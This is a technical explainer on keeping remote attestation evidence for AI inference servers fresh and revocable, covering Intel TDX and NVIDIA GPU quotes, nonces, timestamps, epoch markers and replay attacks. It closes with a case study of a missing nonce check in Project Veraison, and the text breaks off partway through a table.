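# Freshness and revocation of attestation evidence for AI systems

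## What attestation evidence shows and how it goes out of date

Remote attestation lets a computer send another party signed evidence of its hardware and the firmware and software it is running. This matters for AI because the party that owns a model or dataset often does not own the machine that processes it. A developer may want to put its model weights on a rented server, or a hospital may want to send patient records to an AI service, and neither can inspect the machine in person.

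Attestation evidence is a signed statement that a trusted execution environment (TEE) produces about itself. A TEE is a part of a machine that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or change what is inside. Intel's version for servers, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), isolates a whole virtual machine. The signature on the evidence stays valid long after the machine has changed or someone has found a vulnerability in its firmware. Evidence is fresh if it and the verdict on it still hold. Revocation means withdrawing trust from a key, a certificate or a piece of software that verifiers used to accept.

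### From measurement to action

To measure a piece of software is to run it through a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short digest. Change one bit of the software and the digest comes out different. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) sets out how TDX does this. While it creates the virtual machine, the processor computes a 48-byte digest of the machine's virtual firmware and stores it in a register called MRTD, which stays fixed for as long as that virtual machine exists. Four more registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, take in what loads later. Software cannot write a value of its choice into them. It can only extend them:

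RTMR(new) = SHA-384( RTMR(old) ‖ data )

SHA-384 is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The final value depends on every item and on their order. If each stage of the startup measures the next stage before running it, a malicious program that loads third can add a fourth entry but cannot erase the third, which records the program itself.

According to Intel's enabling guide for TDX, the virtual machine requests a report of these registers from the hardware. A small protected program on the same host, the quoting enclave, checks that the report comes from that host and signs it with a private key whose certificates lead back to Intel. The signed report is called a quote. It includes 64 bytes that the virtual machine chooses, which usually contain a nonce (an unpredictable number that shows the quote is recent).

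The verifier checks the quote by comparing its measurements with reference values, which are digests of software that somebody has declared good. It then signs a verdict, called the attestation result, and the relying party acts on it. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes a working system of this kind, Trustee, from the open-source project Confidential Containers. In Trustee, one service holds the reference values and another checks the evidence. A key broker then releases a decryption key or other secret only if the policy allows it, and by default refuses any client without valid evidence.

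### The roles and the two message flows

The names of these roles come from RFC 9334, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes Internet standards. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define seven. The attester, the verifier and the relying party exchange the messages. The other four supply what the judgement depends on:

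- The endorser, usually the hardware maker, vouches for the device and its keys through signed endorsements.
- The reference value provider supplies the known-good measurements.
- The verifier owner writes the appraisal policy, the rules by which the verifier turns all this into a verdict.
- The relying party owner writes a second policy, which governs what the relying party does with a verdict.

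One company may fill several of these roles, but it still helps to distinguish them when thinking about freshness, because each supplier can revise its judgments on its own schedule without telling the attester.

Evidence and results travel by one of two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier and gets back a result, which it may keep and show to several relying parties, as a traveller shows a passport. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result, as an employer checks a reference.

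The choice between the passport and background-check models affects what can go stale. In the passport model, the attester holds a result that ages, and the relying party has to decide how old a result it will accept. In the background-check model, the verifier produces a verdict on request, but the underlying evidence may already be old, and the relying party may keep using a connection for hours after the check. Each new request also depends on the verifier, so a verifier outage stops new connections. In the passport model, an outage causes problems only when the attester needs a new result.

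### A service that runs model release 7

In a hypothetical inference service, an operator rents a server from a cloud provider and runs release 7 of a language model in a TDX virtual machine with one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The model's developer ships the weights encrypted, and its key service releases the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.) lists this use of attestation. A hospital sends patient records to the service. The key service and the hospital are both relying parties, and a separate company runs the verifier. The key service uses the background-check model each time the virtual machine starts, while the hospital uses the passport model.

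The service has two attesters, because the processor's evidence does not cover the state of the GPU. *PAL*M* (2026) notes in its adversary model that the virtual machine must obtain separate evidence from the GPU to check whether the attached device has the expected configuration. According to Intel's documentation (2026), its verification service, Trust Authority, checks the TDX quote itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to a verifier that NVIDIA runs, and puts both sets of findings into one signed token.

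For the example service the combined evidence covers five layers.

| Layer | What the evidence contains | Who supplies the reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Processor firmware | MRSEAM, a digest of the TDX module, with security version numbers | Intel |
| Virtual machine image | MRTD for the virtual firmware; RTMR1 for the kernel and the root hash of the disk | The builder of the image |
| Container policy | MRCONFIGID, a digest of the list of permitted containers | The operator |
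| GPU driver and firmware | A separate report, signed by the GPU | NVIDIA |
| Weights of release 7 | A digest that the startup program adds to RTMR3 | The model's developer |

The TDX module in the first row is Intel's software for managing protected virtual machines. IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024) defines MRSEAM as the measurement of this module. The second row follows dstack's layout, in which the kernel image contains a root hash that fixes the contents of the disk.

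The third row works indirectly, as *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains. The untrusted host sets the digest of the container policy when it launches the virtual machine, and passes the policy itself inside. A policy engine in the virtual machine hashes the policy it receives, compares the result with the digest, and starts only containers that the policy lists. A dishonest host can supply a different policy, but the evidence will then contain a different digest, and the verifier can refuse it.

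*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the GPU attestation procedure from patents, open driver code and experiments. The GPU's report contains 64 measurement records and data identifying the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card. The verifier uses those identifiers to fetch signed files of known-good measurements from NVIDIA, then compares them with the report record by record.

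The last row takes deliberate setup because TDX does not hash model weights by itself. In the example, a startup program inside the measured image hashes the weights file and extends RTMR3 with the hash before loading the weights. Many deployments will skip this step. In the sample token that Intel publishes for a TDX machine with NVIDIA GPUs, RTMR3 and MRCONFIGID are all zeros, so a verifier could not tell from those fields which containers or model the machine was running.

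Even with all five layers in place, the evidence does not show how the software behaves, because a digest only identifies a file. Imamura, drawing on an earlier point by Sadeghi and Stüble, notes that if the software is closed, the verifier cannot work out the reference value itself and can confirm only that something with that digest is running. The hospital can learn that the machine loaded release 7, but it has to rely on the developer's word or on other proof that release 7 gives sound medical summaries and does not leak the records it reads.

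Attestation evidence also omits events after the measurement. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's counterpart to TDX, explains that a report describes the initial state and so does not show a later exploit. The runtime registers help only where software records a change in them, and an attacker can take over a running process through a malformed request without loading a new file for the software to record. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) criticises designs in which the CPU checks the weights before the GPU uses them, because an attacker may alter the weights in between. It proposes doing both on the GPU. A TDX quote also has no field for the building that houses the server. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a separate assurance that a confidential virtual machine runs in a data centre.

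### Two ways of going stale

Suppose the example service produces a quote on 1 March and the verifier accepts it. On 3 March the operator restarts the virtual machine with an altered startup program. The quote still describes the virtual machine as it was before the restart.

Suppose instead that nobody touches the machine, and on 3 March Intel discloses a flaw in that version of the TDX module. The quote still describes the machine correctly, but the verdict is out of date because people now know about a flaw they did not know about two days earlier.

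Under RFC 9334's definition of "fresh", the claims in the evidence must still reflect the attester's latest state, and the verifier must have reached its result using the latest policy, endorsements and reference values. Designers can easily build a system that checks only the first condition, because the word "fresh" suggests recent evidence.

The remedies also differ. An altered machine requires new evidence, but when only the knowledge has changed, a verifier that has kept the old quote can re-evaluate it using the new information without contacting the machine. Neither remedy can replace the other. A verifier that lacks information about a flaw will wrongly approve a machine that has it, even if the quote is only one second old. This can happen even when the verifier follows Intel's rules, because Intel's lists of acceptable firmware currently expire 30 days after download, so a verifier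 can be using one that is nearly a month old. A verifier with current lists will still approve an old quote from when the machine was healthy if it does not check when the machine made the quote.

Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may have collected the values in its evidence long before it signed them. If the example service has run since January, a quote it signs today contains a weights digest computed in January. A nonce shows that the signature is recent, but not when the digest was computed. This is harmless for MRTD, since that register cannot change during the life of the virtual machine. It is more of a concern for the weights, which are now in GPU memory and could have changed since January.

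No scheme can fully prevent evidence from going out of date, because the machine or the policy can change immediately after the verdict. Birkholz and colleagues say the goal is only to make the evidence recent enough for the verifier or relying party to accept.

### Five changes and what catches them

| What changes | Example from the service | What is out of date | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
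| Machine state | The operator restarts the virtual machine with a startup program that copies prompts to disk | The description of the machine | New evidence, tied to a time by a nonce, timestamp or epoch |
| Reference values | The developer withdraws release 7 and removes its digest from the accepted list | The verdict | Comparison with the current version of the list |
| Firmware security status | Intel publishes a flaw in the TDX module that the server runs | The verdict | Comparison of the security version in the quote with Intel's current data |
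| Signing key | A thief extracts the server's attestation key | The verdict, and trust in any quote under that key | A revocation check on the key's certificates |
| Policy | The verifier's owner starts to require a match on the container policy, which the old rules ignored | The verdict | A new judgement under the current policy |

In the first row's check, new evidence reveals the altered startup program because the restart produces new measurements, but it does not reveal an attacker who got into the running virtual machine and left the measured files unchanged.

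The fourth row is the hardest case to handle, because a thief with the key can produce new quotes with correct nonces and whatever measurements the verifier expects. These quotes pass all the freshness checks, and revocation helps only after someone has noticed the theft and published it.

### Why a valid signature settles none of the five

A signature check is a calculation on the public key, the signed message and the signature. Anyone who stores the quote of 1 March stores all three, so repeating the check in June or in ten years gives the same result. None of the changes in the table affects these inputs. The restart changes the machine, the developer's withdrawal changes a list, Intel's advisory changes what people know about a version number, and a new policy changes the verifier's rules. A theft changes who can use the private key, but the public key stays the same.

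Intel's guide lists the signature as one of four checks. A valid signature shows that a genuine Intel processor made the quote, assuming the key has stayed secret. The verifier has to check the firmware level, the measurements and the data supplied by the virtual machine separately. Similarly, Gu and colleagues point out that secure boot on an NVIDIA GPU shows that the signed firmware is authentic, but authentic firmware may still have vulnerabilities, or NVIDIA may have revoked it.

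*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026), a study of open-source verifier software, shows that when a verifier relies on the signature, an adversary who captured one accepted exchange could replay it to obtain approval at any later time. The replay would work whatever had happened to the machine since, as long as the stored reference value and key stayed the same.

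A verifier's signature on a result also doesn't show that the machine is up to date. Intel's sample token was issued on 16 June 2026 and expires 300 seconds later, and its GPU findings are all good. But its TDX section lists the firmware status as "OutOfDate", with a firmware date of 14 May 2025 and six security advisories against it. The service still signed and issued this token, leaving the relying party to decide what to do about the status. A hospital whose software checked only the signature and expiry time would send its records to that machine.

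## Choosing between nonces, timestamps and epochs

Only new evidence can reveal that a machine has been altered, so the verifier has to know when the machine signed its evidence. RFC 9334 describes three ways to find out. The verifier can send the machine a nonce to sign, the machine can sign the time on its own clock, or a third party can send everyone a new value at intervals and the machine can sign the latest one.

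An appendix to the RFC gives short names to the events that matter:

- VG: the attester obtains a value, such as a weights digest, that will go into evidence.
- NS: the verifier or relying party sends a nonce.
- EG: the attester generates and signs the evidence.
- RG: the verifier judges the evidence and generates a result.
- OP: the relying party acts on the result, for instance by sending a patient record.
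- RX: the result expires.

A letter in brackets shows whose clock supplied the time: a for the attester, v for the verifier, r for the relying party. EG(a) is the time of signing on the attester's clock.

### Nonces

The verifier picks an unpredictable number, notes the time and sends the number to the attester (NS). The attester puts it into the evidence and signs (EG). When the evidence arrives, the verifier checks that the number matches the one it sent and judges the rest (RG), provided that

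RG(v) − NS(v) < limit

The verifier records both the time it sends the nonce (NS) and the time it judges the evidence (RG), so its clock doesn't need to be synchronised with the attester's. The attester cannot sign a nonce before receiving it, so the evidence is generated (EG) after NS, and the signature is at most RG − NS old. If the verifier sends a nonce at 12:00:00 and judges the evidence at 12:00:08, the signature is at most eight seconds old. A slow network can make the verifier overestimate the signature's age but not underestimate it.

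To use a nonce, the verifier must trust its own random number generator, a clock that runs at roughly the right speed, and the attester's signing hardware. It must also check that the nonce in the evidence matches the one it sent, which the Project Veraison schemes failed to do.

To cover values collected before signing, such as the weights digest from January, Birkholz and colleagues add the time that a value waited:

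RG(v) − NS(v) + (EG(a) − VG(a)) < limit

The attester measures the added interval, so the verifier depends on the attester's clock, but only to measure a duration. By March, the January digest would fail this test under any sensible limit. The startup program would have to hash the weights again, or the policy would have to exempt the digest.

### Length, unpredictability, single use and expiry

*Requesting a Freshness Nonce for Attestation Evidence in Certificate Signing Requests* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026), a draft IETF standard, has the most concrete rules for nonces. It requires each nonce to have at least 64 bits of randomness, be 8 to 64 bytes long, and never be reused.

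A nonce must be unpredictable. Suppose a verifier uses a counter instead and has reached 5,000. While the machine is healthy, its operator collects and stores quotes containing 5,001 to 6,000. The operator then restarts the machine with altered software and answers the next thousand challenges with the stored quotes. Every signature is valid, every number matches, and RG − NS is a fraction of a second. The rule fails because the operator knew each number before the verifier sent it. With 64 random bits, an operator who stored a billion quotes for guessed nonces would have about one chance in 18 billion of holding a quote that matches a given challenge.

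Random nonces can also repeat by accident. A fleet of 10,000 machines checked every five minutes uses about a billion nonces a year, and the chance that at least two of a billion random 64-bit values match is roughly 3%. A repeat helps an attacker only if the attacker has stored a quote with that nonce from a suitable machine, so the practical risk is small. A 32-byte nonce removes that risk and fits within the 64 bytes that a TDX quote allows.

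Single use means the verifier deletes a nonce the first time evidence arrives with it. Otherwise, anyone who copies accepted evidence can present it again until the nonce expires.

A nonce's expiry time limits how old the evidence can be, and it is easy to set it too long. The examples in Tschofenig and colleagues' draft show a nonce that stays valid for 600 seconds. That leaves time for a dishonest operator to obtain a quote in the first second, restart the machine with altered software, and submit the quote nine minutes later. The long limit makes some sense for certificates, because the machine may have to generate a key pair before it replies. A key service that communicates with a running machine can probably use a limit of seconds.

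### What nonces cost the verifier

The verifier keeps a record of each nonce until evidence arrives or the nonce expires, and an attacker can exploit this by requesting nonces and never replying. At 100,000 requests a second and a 600-second expiry, 60 million records accumulate, taking up 6 gigabytes if each is 100 bytes. A 30-second expiry reduces that to 300 megabytes. Tschofenig and colleagues also recommend a cap on outstanding nonces, rate limits, and tying each nonce to an authenticated requester where possible.

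The example service has two attesters, and the nonce must reach both. If only the TDX quote contains it, the operator can attach a GPU report from last month. In the draft, a lead attester passes the nonce to the others. Some devices accept only nonces of certain lengths, so a specification may define a way to convert the nonce for them. The conversion must preserve enough randomness, and the verifier must be able to repeat it.

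Nonces work best in the background-check model. The key service asks the verifier for a nonce, relays it to the machine, and can later check on its own clock how long ago it did so. In the passport model the hospital receives a result that already exists, so a nonce from the hospital cannot be inside it. The RFC's solution is for the hospital to send a nonce anyway. The attester returns the nonce with the result and the time that has passed since it made the evidence, and it can sign the two together. Writing RR for the moment the attester passes on the result, the hospital checks that

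OP(r) − NS(r) + (RR(a) − EG(a)) < limit

The result may also state a lifetime, RX(v) − RG(v), and the RFC lets the hospital check that OP(r) − NS(r) is shorter. This check is weak by itself because the hospital starts counting only when it sends its nonce. A result generated on Monday with a five-minute lifetime would therefore still pass on Friday. Only the attester's own figure for the elapsed time reveals the delay, so the hospital has to trust the attester's clock, which is the dependence nonces were supposed to avoid.

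An earlier version of the certificate draft, *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026), describes another arrangement, in which the verifier copies the nonce from the evidence into the result so that the relying party can compare it. The hospital could then itself supply the nonce for the evidence, but it would have to wait for a new quote and a new verdict each time, and would lose the convenience of the passport model.

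### Timestamps

With timestamps, the attester sends one message and needs nothing from the verifier beforehand. It reads its clock, puts the time into the evidence and signs (EG). The verifier accepts if

RG(v) − EG(a) ≤ limit

The verifier computes the age of timestamped evidence by subtracting the attester's timestamp from the time on its own clock, so the true age is the computed age plus however far the attester's clock is ahead of the verifier's. Suppose the attester's clock is two minutes fast and the limit is five minutes. Evidence made at 12:00 is stamped 12:02, and the verifier accepts it until 12:07, when it is seven minutes old. If the attester's clock is two minutes slow, the verifier starts rejecting the evidence after three minutes.

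Birkholz and colleagues advise a limit large enough to allow for the greatest permitted difference between the clocks, so that machines with slow clocks still pass. This makes the error count twice. A verifier that wants to accept all evidence up to age A, with clocks up to S apart, must set the limit to A + S. A fast clock then adds S again:

oldest evidence accepted = A + 2S

For five-minute evidence and clocks up to a minute apart, the true bound is seven minutes.

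This holds only if the clock is correct. An operator who controls the clock can set it forward to next Tuesday, collect a quote while the machine is healthy, alter the machine, and present the quote on Tuesday. The verifier will compute an age of about zero. The rule above accepts any future date, so a verifier should also refuse evidence dated more than S in the future. That check doesn't stop this attack, because the quote is no longer dated in the future when the operator presents it. As with the counter, anyone can predict the time, so the security of timestamps depends on how well the clock is protected.

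That is a serious problem for rented servers. According to the RFC, many TEEs can only read a clock outside the protected environment, which makes the time unreliable. The hardware maker can vouch for a better clock in an endorsement, and the evidence will usually also need claims about how the machine keeps it synchronised. Without the endorsement and these claims, anyone checking the example service's evidence must rely mostly on the operator for the accuracy of its timestamp.

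Timestamps are much more useful in attestation results, because the verifier signs the results and the hospital already trusts the verifier. The hospital checks that OP(r) < RX(v) each time it sends a record. It still needs a correct clock. If its clock is ten minutes slow, the hospital will accept a five-minute token like Intel's for fifteen minutes.

A timestamp can also date each value separately, so a verifier can require a recent weights digest but accept an old firmware measurement. The verifier stores nothing per machine. However, anyone can reuse the same evidence until it reaches the age limit, unless the verifier keeps a record of what it has accepted.

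For machines with a protected but unsynchronised clock, the RFC suggests combining nonces with timestamps. Suppose the verifier sends a nonce at 12:00:00.0 and by 12:00:00.4 has a reply in which the machine's clock reads 5,000 seconds. A later quote with a reading of 8,600 seconds must come from between 13:00:00.0 and 13:00:00.4, allowing for clock drift. The verifier can use this one exchange to date many later quotes, until the drift grows too large or the clock restarts.

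### Epochs

In an epoch scheme, a third party keeps time for everyone. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) calls this party the Epoch Bell. The document is another draft IETF standard, at version 05 as of 3 July 2026, and its details may still change.

The Bell sends out a signed value, called a marker, at intervals. Each party that receives it enters a new epoch. The attester includes the latest marker in its evidence and signs the evidence. The verifier accepts the evidence if the marker is in its epoch window, a short list of recent markers. The size of the window doesn't depend on the number of machines. Only the Bell needs a clock, but everyone has to trust that clock and the Bell's signing key.

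In the passport model, the verifier also puts the marker into the result. If the attester presents that result after the next marker has gone out, it adds the newer marker to the message. The hospital accepts the result if it has received the newer marker and still has the older one in its window.

According to Birkholz and colleagues, the Bell can broadcast its markers, send them to subscribers or answer individual requests. The draft defines these types:

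| Marker | Contents | What the receiver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Time tag | The time, in a compact binary format | A rule for how old a time it accepts |
| Time-stamp record (two encodings) | A time-stamping authority's record, under the Bell's signature instead of the authority's | The same |
| Epoch tick | A value that all parties share | The recent ticks |
| Tick list | Several ticks, for use in order | The next unused tick |
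| Counter | A number that only rises | The highest number accepted so far |
| Epoclet | The time in whole seconds and a 32-byte authentication code | The secret key and a synchronised clock |

The epoclet, a late addition to the draft, is for a verifier that runs on many servers. If one server issues an ordinary nonce and the evidence goes to another, the second server has no record of the nonce. With epoclets, the servers share a secret key, so any of them can check an epoclet that another issued. An epoclet takes 44 to 64 bytes, so it fits where a nonce would go. However, no server keeps track of which epoclets have come back, so nothing prevents reuse, and anyone who steals the shared key can make epoclets for future dates.

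Counters and time tags are easy to guess, and the draft allows an attester to use either the bare value or the whole signed marker. If the attester uses a bare counter, an operator can prepare evidence for future epochs in advance. The evidence should instead contain the signed marker, or a hash of it where space is short, as in a TDX quote, because the operator can't guess the Bell's signature.

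Tick lists are for links with long delays, where the machine receives its ticks well in advance. A machine that already holds tomorrow's ticks can sign evidence today that will look fresh tomorrow, so tick lists suit a remote sensor better than a server whose operator is the suspected attacker.

### The handover between epochs

Markers reach different parties at different times. If the verifier accepts only the current marker and moves to a new epoch while evidence with the old one is in transit, it will reject that evidence even if the machine is honest. The verifier can request a retry, or it can also accept the previous marker, as *Epoch Markers* suggests for slow links.

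Accepting both roughly doubles the possible age. Let each epoch last E, so that the Bell sends marker 1 at time 0, marker 2 at E and marker 3 at 2E. A machine signs evidence with marker 1 just after time 0. The verifier keeps accepting marker 1 until marker 3 arrives, which happens at 2E plus a delivery delay D. Therefore

oldest evidence accepted ≈ 2E + D

With five-minute epochs (E) and a ten-second delay (D), the bound on the age of evidence is ten minutes and ten seconds. To keep evidence under five minutes old, the Bell would have to send a marker every 145 seconds. Accepting only the current marker reduces the bound to E + D but causes evidence to be rejected at every handover.

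Very short epochs need a longer window. If an epoch lasts five seconds and a marker can take ten seconds to reach the slowest machine, the verifier must accept at least three markers. With three markers, the bound becomes 3E + D, or 25 seconds.

A dishonest operator can exploit the whole period during which evidence is accepted. In *Epoch Markers*, Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attester can make evidence while in a good state and release it later, as long as the epoch remains acceptable. The same attack works with a nonce that expires slowly. Ten-minute nonces are no better in this respect than five-minute epochs with an overlap.

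### Attacks on markers

An attacker who can forge markers can hold every participant in one epoch forever. The Bell's signature prevents this as long as the Bell's signing key is safe. An attacker who steals the key can create markers for future epochs and collect evidence for them across the whole fleet. The verifier's owner should therefore plan how to replace the key and set in advance which Bell and marker types the verifier accepts.

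An attacker who controls the network can interfere with epoch markers without having the key. If the attacker drops markers, a machine or verifier stays in an old epoch, and the verifier usually rejects the evidence. Sequence numbers can reveal missing or reordered markers, but as Birkholz and colleagues point out in the RFC, they do not stop an attacker who delays everything. A compromised router could delay the markers sent to the verifier so that the verifier accepts evidence made before an attack on the machine. The attacker then controls D in the formula above.

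A verifier with a timer can refuse evidence when the next epoch marker is overdue. This detects a sudden gap but not a delay that grows by one second each epoch. The verifier can detect both if the markers contain a signed time that it compares with its own clock. Most verifiers run on ordinary servers that have a clock, so this check is easy to add.

An epoch marker does not prevent evidence from being copied and reused within the epoch, because all machines use the same marker and may use it repeatedly. The draft recommends putting a verifier's nonce in the evidence next to the marker, which gives each session a unique value but brings back the drawbacks of nonces. For large fleets, it recommends that each piece of evidence at least identify the machine that made it. The verifier can also hash the signed content of each piece of evidence it accepts and store the hash until the marker leaves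 the window. For 10,000 machines that each submit evidence once per epoch, a two-epoch window and 32-byte hashes, this takes 640 kilobytes. It prevents the same evidence from being accepted twice, but does not stop a thief who presents stolen evidence before the machine that made it does.

### Ten thousand machines, judged every five minutes

Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 attesters every five minutes. With nonces, it must issue about 33 a second, or 2.88 million a day. If each nonce expires after 60 seconds and nobody abuses the service, the verifier stores at most 2,000 records at once. With five-minute epochs, the Bell issues one marker per epoch, or 288 a day, and the verifier stores two markers at a time.

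Generating 33 nonces a second is a trivial load for a server. It takes less work than checking 33 signatures a second, which the verifier has to do whether it uses nonces or epochs. On networks without true broadcast, 10,000 machines still need 10,000 copies of the epoch marker, although any cache can supply them because the copies are identical.

Epochs can make the peak load worse. If every machine replies within ten seconds of receiving a marker, the verifier gets 1,000 pieces of evidence a second and then nothing for almost five minutes. Machines can wait a random time before replying to spread the load, but if they sign the evidence before waiting, it ages during the wait.

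At this size, load alone is a poor reason to choose epochs and accept evidence more than ten minutes old. The case for epochs is stronger when the verifier cannot easily send messages to the machines, or when several verifiers need to judge the same evidence, since each would otherwise send its own nonce and require its own quote.

### Certificate requests

To get a certificate, a machine sends a certificate signing request to a certificate authority (CA), which certifies that a public key belongs to that machine. The request can include attestation evidence, for instance to show that the private key is inside protected hardware. In the example service, the virtual machine could use this certificate to identify itself to the hospital.

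The certificate request is normally a single message, so the CA has no earlier opportunity to send a nonce. Using a nonce therefore adds a round trip, as Tschofenig and colleagues note. The machine first asks the CA for a nonce, and may specify its length. The CA generates the nonce or gets it from a verifier, and returns it, optionally with an expiry. The machine then generates its key pair and evidence, and sends the evidence with the certificate request. The CA forwards the evidence to the verifier and issues the certificate if the result is good.

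The CA does not read the evidence, so it cannot use it to tell which nonce belongs to the request. It has to link the request to the exchange that supplied the nonce through a shared transaction number, the same encrypted session or a web cookie. If it cannot, Tschofenig and colleagues forbid it from treating the request as a reply to that nonce.

The meaning of an empty nonce changed between versions of the draft. In the May 2026 version, it meant the CA could not provide a nonce. In the July and October versions, it means the CA does not need proof of freshness. Software written to the May version could treat "no proof needed" as a failure, or a newer client could treat an older CA's failure as permission to send old evidence. Anyone who connects two implementations should check which version each one follows.

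One extra round trip hardly matters for a certificate that lasts months, but it matters more if machines renew every few minutes over a slow link. A timestamp or a marker that the machine already holds would avoid that trip, though the draft leaves those methods to other specifications.

### Matching the mechanism to the deployment

| Deployment | Mechanism | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| A key service releases model weights when a machine starts | Nonce in the background-check model | An expiry of seconds, and the same nonce in the CPU and GPU evidence |
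| A hospital accepts a result that the machine holds | Time and expiry signed by the verifier | The hospital's own clock |
| One verifier runs on many servers | Epoclet, or ordinary nonces in a shared database | Theft of the shared key; repeated use of an epoclet |
| Several verifiers judge one large fleet | Epoch markers | An age of up to 2E + D, delayed markers, and copies within an epoch |
| Evidence travels over a one-way link | Timestamp from a protected clock | Clock error, which can count twice |
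| A machine has a protected clock that nobody has synchronised | One nonce exchange, then timestamps | Drift and restarts |
| A machine requests a certificate | Nonce obtained before the request | The link between the two exchanges, and the meaning of an empty nonce |
| The suspected attacker controls the machine's clock | Nonce, or signed epoch markers | Any timestamp in the evidence, which proves nothing |

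## Binding evidence to a session and testing that replays are rejected

A nonce stops replay only if the attester's hardware signs it and the verifier compares the signed value with the one it sent. A verifier that skips the comparison appears to work in daily use, because honest machines still pass.

### Where the nonce goes

Each type of evidence that an AI server is likely to produce has a field for data that the hardware did not measure:

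| Evidence | Field for the nonce | Measurements under the same signature |
|---|---|---|
| TPM quote | ExtraData, which holds the caller's "qualifying data" | A digest of selected PCRs |
| AMD SEV-SNP report | REPORT_DATA | The virtual machine's launch measurement |
| Intel TDX quote | The 64 bytes of report data | MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR3 |
| NVIDIA GPU report | A 32-byte nonce | The GPU's measurement records |

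A TPM (Trusted Platform Module) is a security chip that keeps measurements in registers called PCRs. Software can only extend these registers, as with the RTMRs in TDX.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) note in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that AMD's firmware copies REPORT_DATA into the signed report without interpreting it. The signature is valid whether the field holds a nonce, a hash or zeros, so the verifier has to work out what the bytes should be and compare them with those in the report.

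The nonce must be inside the signed data, because an attacker can change anything outside that data without invalidating the signature. Project Veraison, the open-source verifier software, accepts one kind of TPM evidence as four consecutive items: a 16-byte identifier for the machine, a length, the signed structure and the signature. If the nonce were next to the identifier, an operator could reuse one valid quote by overwriting the nonce for each new challenge, and the signature would still verify. The identifier can safely be outside the signed structure because Veraison uses it to look up the machine's public key, so a false identifier normally makes the signature check fail.

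The same signature also has to cover the measurements. GitLab's *User data in TPM attestation vulnerable to MITM* (2023) describes a flaw in Constellation, a system for running clusters of confidential virtual machines. Constellation tied its user data, such as the digest of a public key, to the right TPM but not to the state of its PCRs. A privileged insider at the cloud provider could therefore have added their own machine to a customer's cluster. Version 2.5.2 fixed the flaw.

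A deployment often needs to bind more than a nonce, in which case the attester can hash the items together. SHA-512 produces exactly the 64 bytes that a TDX quote allows. The verifier needs every item to recompute the hash. Each item should have a fixed length or a length prefix, because otherwise an attacker might move bytes from the end of one item to the start of the next without changing the hash.

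### Tying processor evidence to GPU evidence

The example service's TDX quote and GPU report have separate signatures, so both must contain the current nonce.

Intel's client software can collect a report from every supported GPU in a machine, up to eight per request, using a nonce from the verifier. In Intel's sample token, two GPUs have the same nonce, and the claim `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` is true for each. A policy should require that claim for every GPU, and the relying party should also check that the nonce is the one issued for this request. The token's `x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-nonce-matches` claims concern a reply about certificate revocation status, so a policy that required only those would accept an old GPU report.

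According to Intel, the client's GPU adapter generates the nonce in GPU-only attestation. The client runs on the attester's side, so a matching nonce would prove only that the report contains a number the attester chose. Intel advises against relying on GPU-only attestation, but its reason is that a GPU needs a confidential virtual machine to form a complete protected environment.

Intel's service waits for NVIDIA's, and Intel warns that the nonce may expire if the response is slow. It recommends that clients retry. A retry should use a new nonce and collect both pieces of evidence again, since reusing the piece that succeeded would pair old evidence with new.

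Matching nonces show that the processor's and GPU's evidence is recent, but not that the two devices work together. An operator could send the nonce to a healthy H100 in another rack and submit its report while the virtual machine used a GPU with vulnerable firmware.

The measured software inside the virtual machine can close this gap. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange keys to encrypt the traffic between them. The startup program should request the report from the GPU at the other end of that encrypted channel, and refuse to load the weights if the report fails. It can then request a TDX quote with

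report data = SHA-512( nonce ‖ SHA-384(GPU report) )

The GPU report must exist before the TDX quote is generated, because the quote includes the report's digest. If the operator substitutes another GPU report, even one with the right nonce, the digest no longer matches. If the operator alters the startup program so that it hashes a report from somewhere else, the measurements in the TDX quote change. With several GPUs, the program can hash all the reports in a fixed order, and the policy should state how many GPUs to expect so that the operator cannot leave one out.

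### A verifier that never compared the nonce

*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (August 2026) describes a missing check that Anton Sokolov of the Tyche Institute in Tallinn found while working on signed records of AI agents' actions. His own small verifier had rejected replayed evidence, but when he switched to Veraison, it did not reject it.

Sokolov ran Veraison on one workstation, with a software emulator in place of a TPM chip. He extended four PCRs with one measurement each. Three were stand-ins for the firmware, boot loader and kernel, and the fourth was the digest of an agent's recorded result. He gave Veraison the emulator's public key and the expected digest of the four PCRs. For each test he opened a session, received a 32-byte nonce, put it in the quote's qualifying data and submitted the quote. Veraison returned a signed result, in which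 "affirming" means that the evidence passed and "contraindicated" means that the relying party should not trust it.

He first tried three cases:

- An honest quote came back affirming. A separate program confirmed that its signature was valid and its digest was correct.
- A quote made after he had changed the measurement in the fourth PCR came back contraindicated.
- A quote with one altered byte in the signed structure came back contraindicated, with a message that the signature check had failed.

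Veraison's module for this type of TPM evidence, tpm-enacttrust, had a flaw that most people testing a verifier would miss if they saw only these results. The module checked the signature and the PCR digest but never read ExtraData, so a quote captured in one session would pass in any later session. Sokolov searched the module's source for "nonce" and "extradata" and found neither word.

The omission did not show in the signed result because Veraison's general session code generated the session's nonce and copied it into the result as eat_nonce. A relying party that compared eat_nonce with the current session's nonce would always find a match, even when the quote contained a nonce from months earlier.

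Veraison leaves the comparison to the module for each type of evidence, which it calls a scheme. Sokolov read the source of five:

| Scheme | Type of evidence | Compares the nonce? |
|---|---|---|
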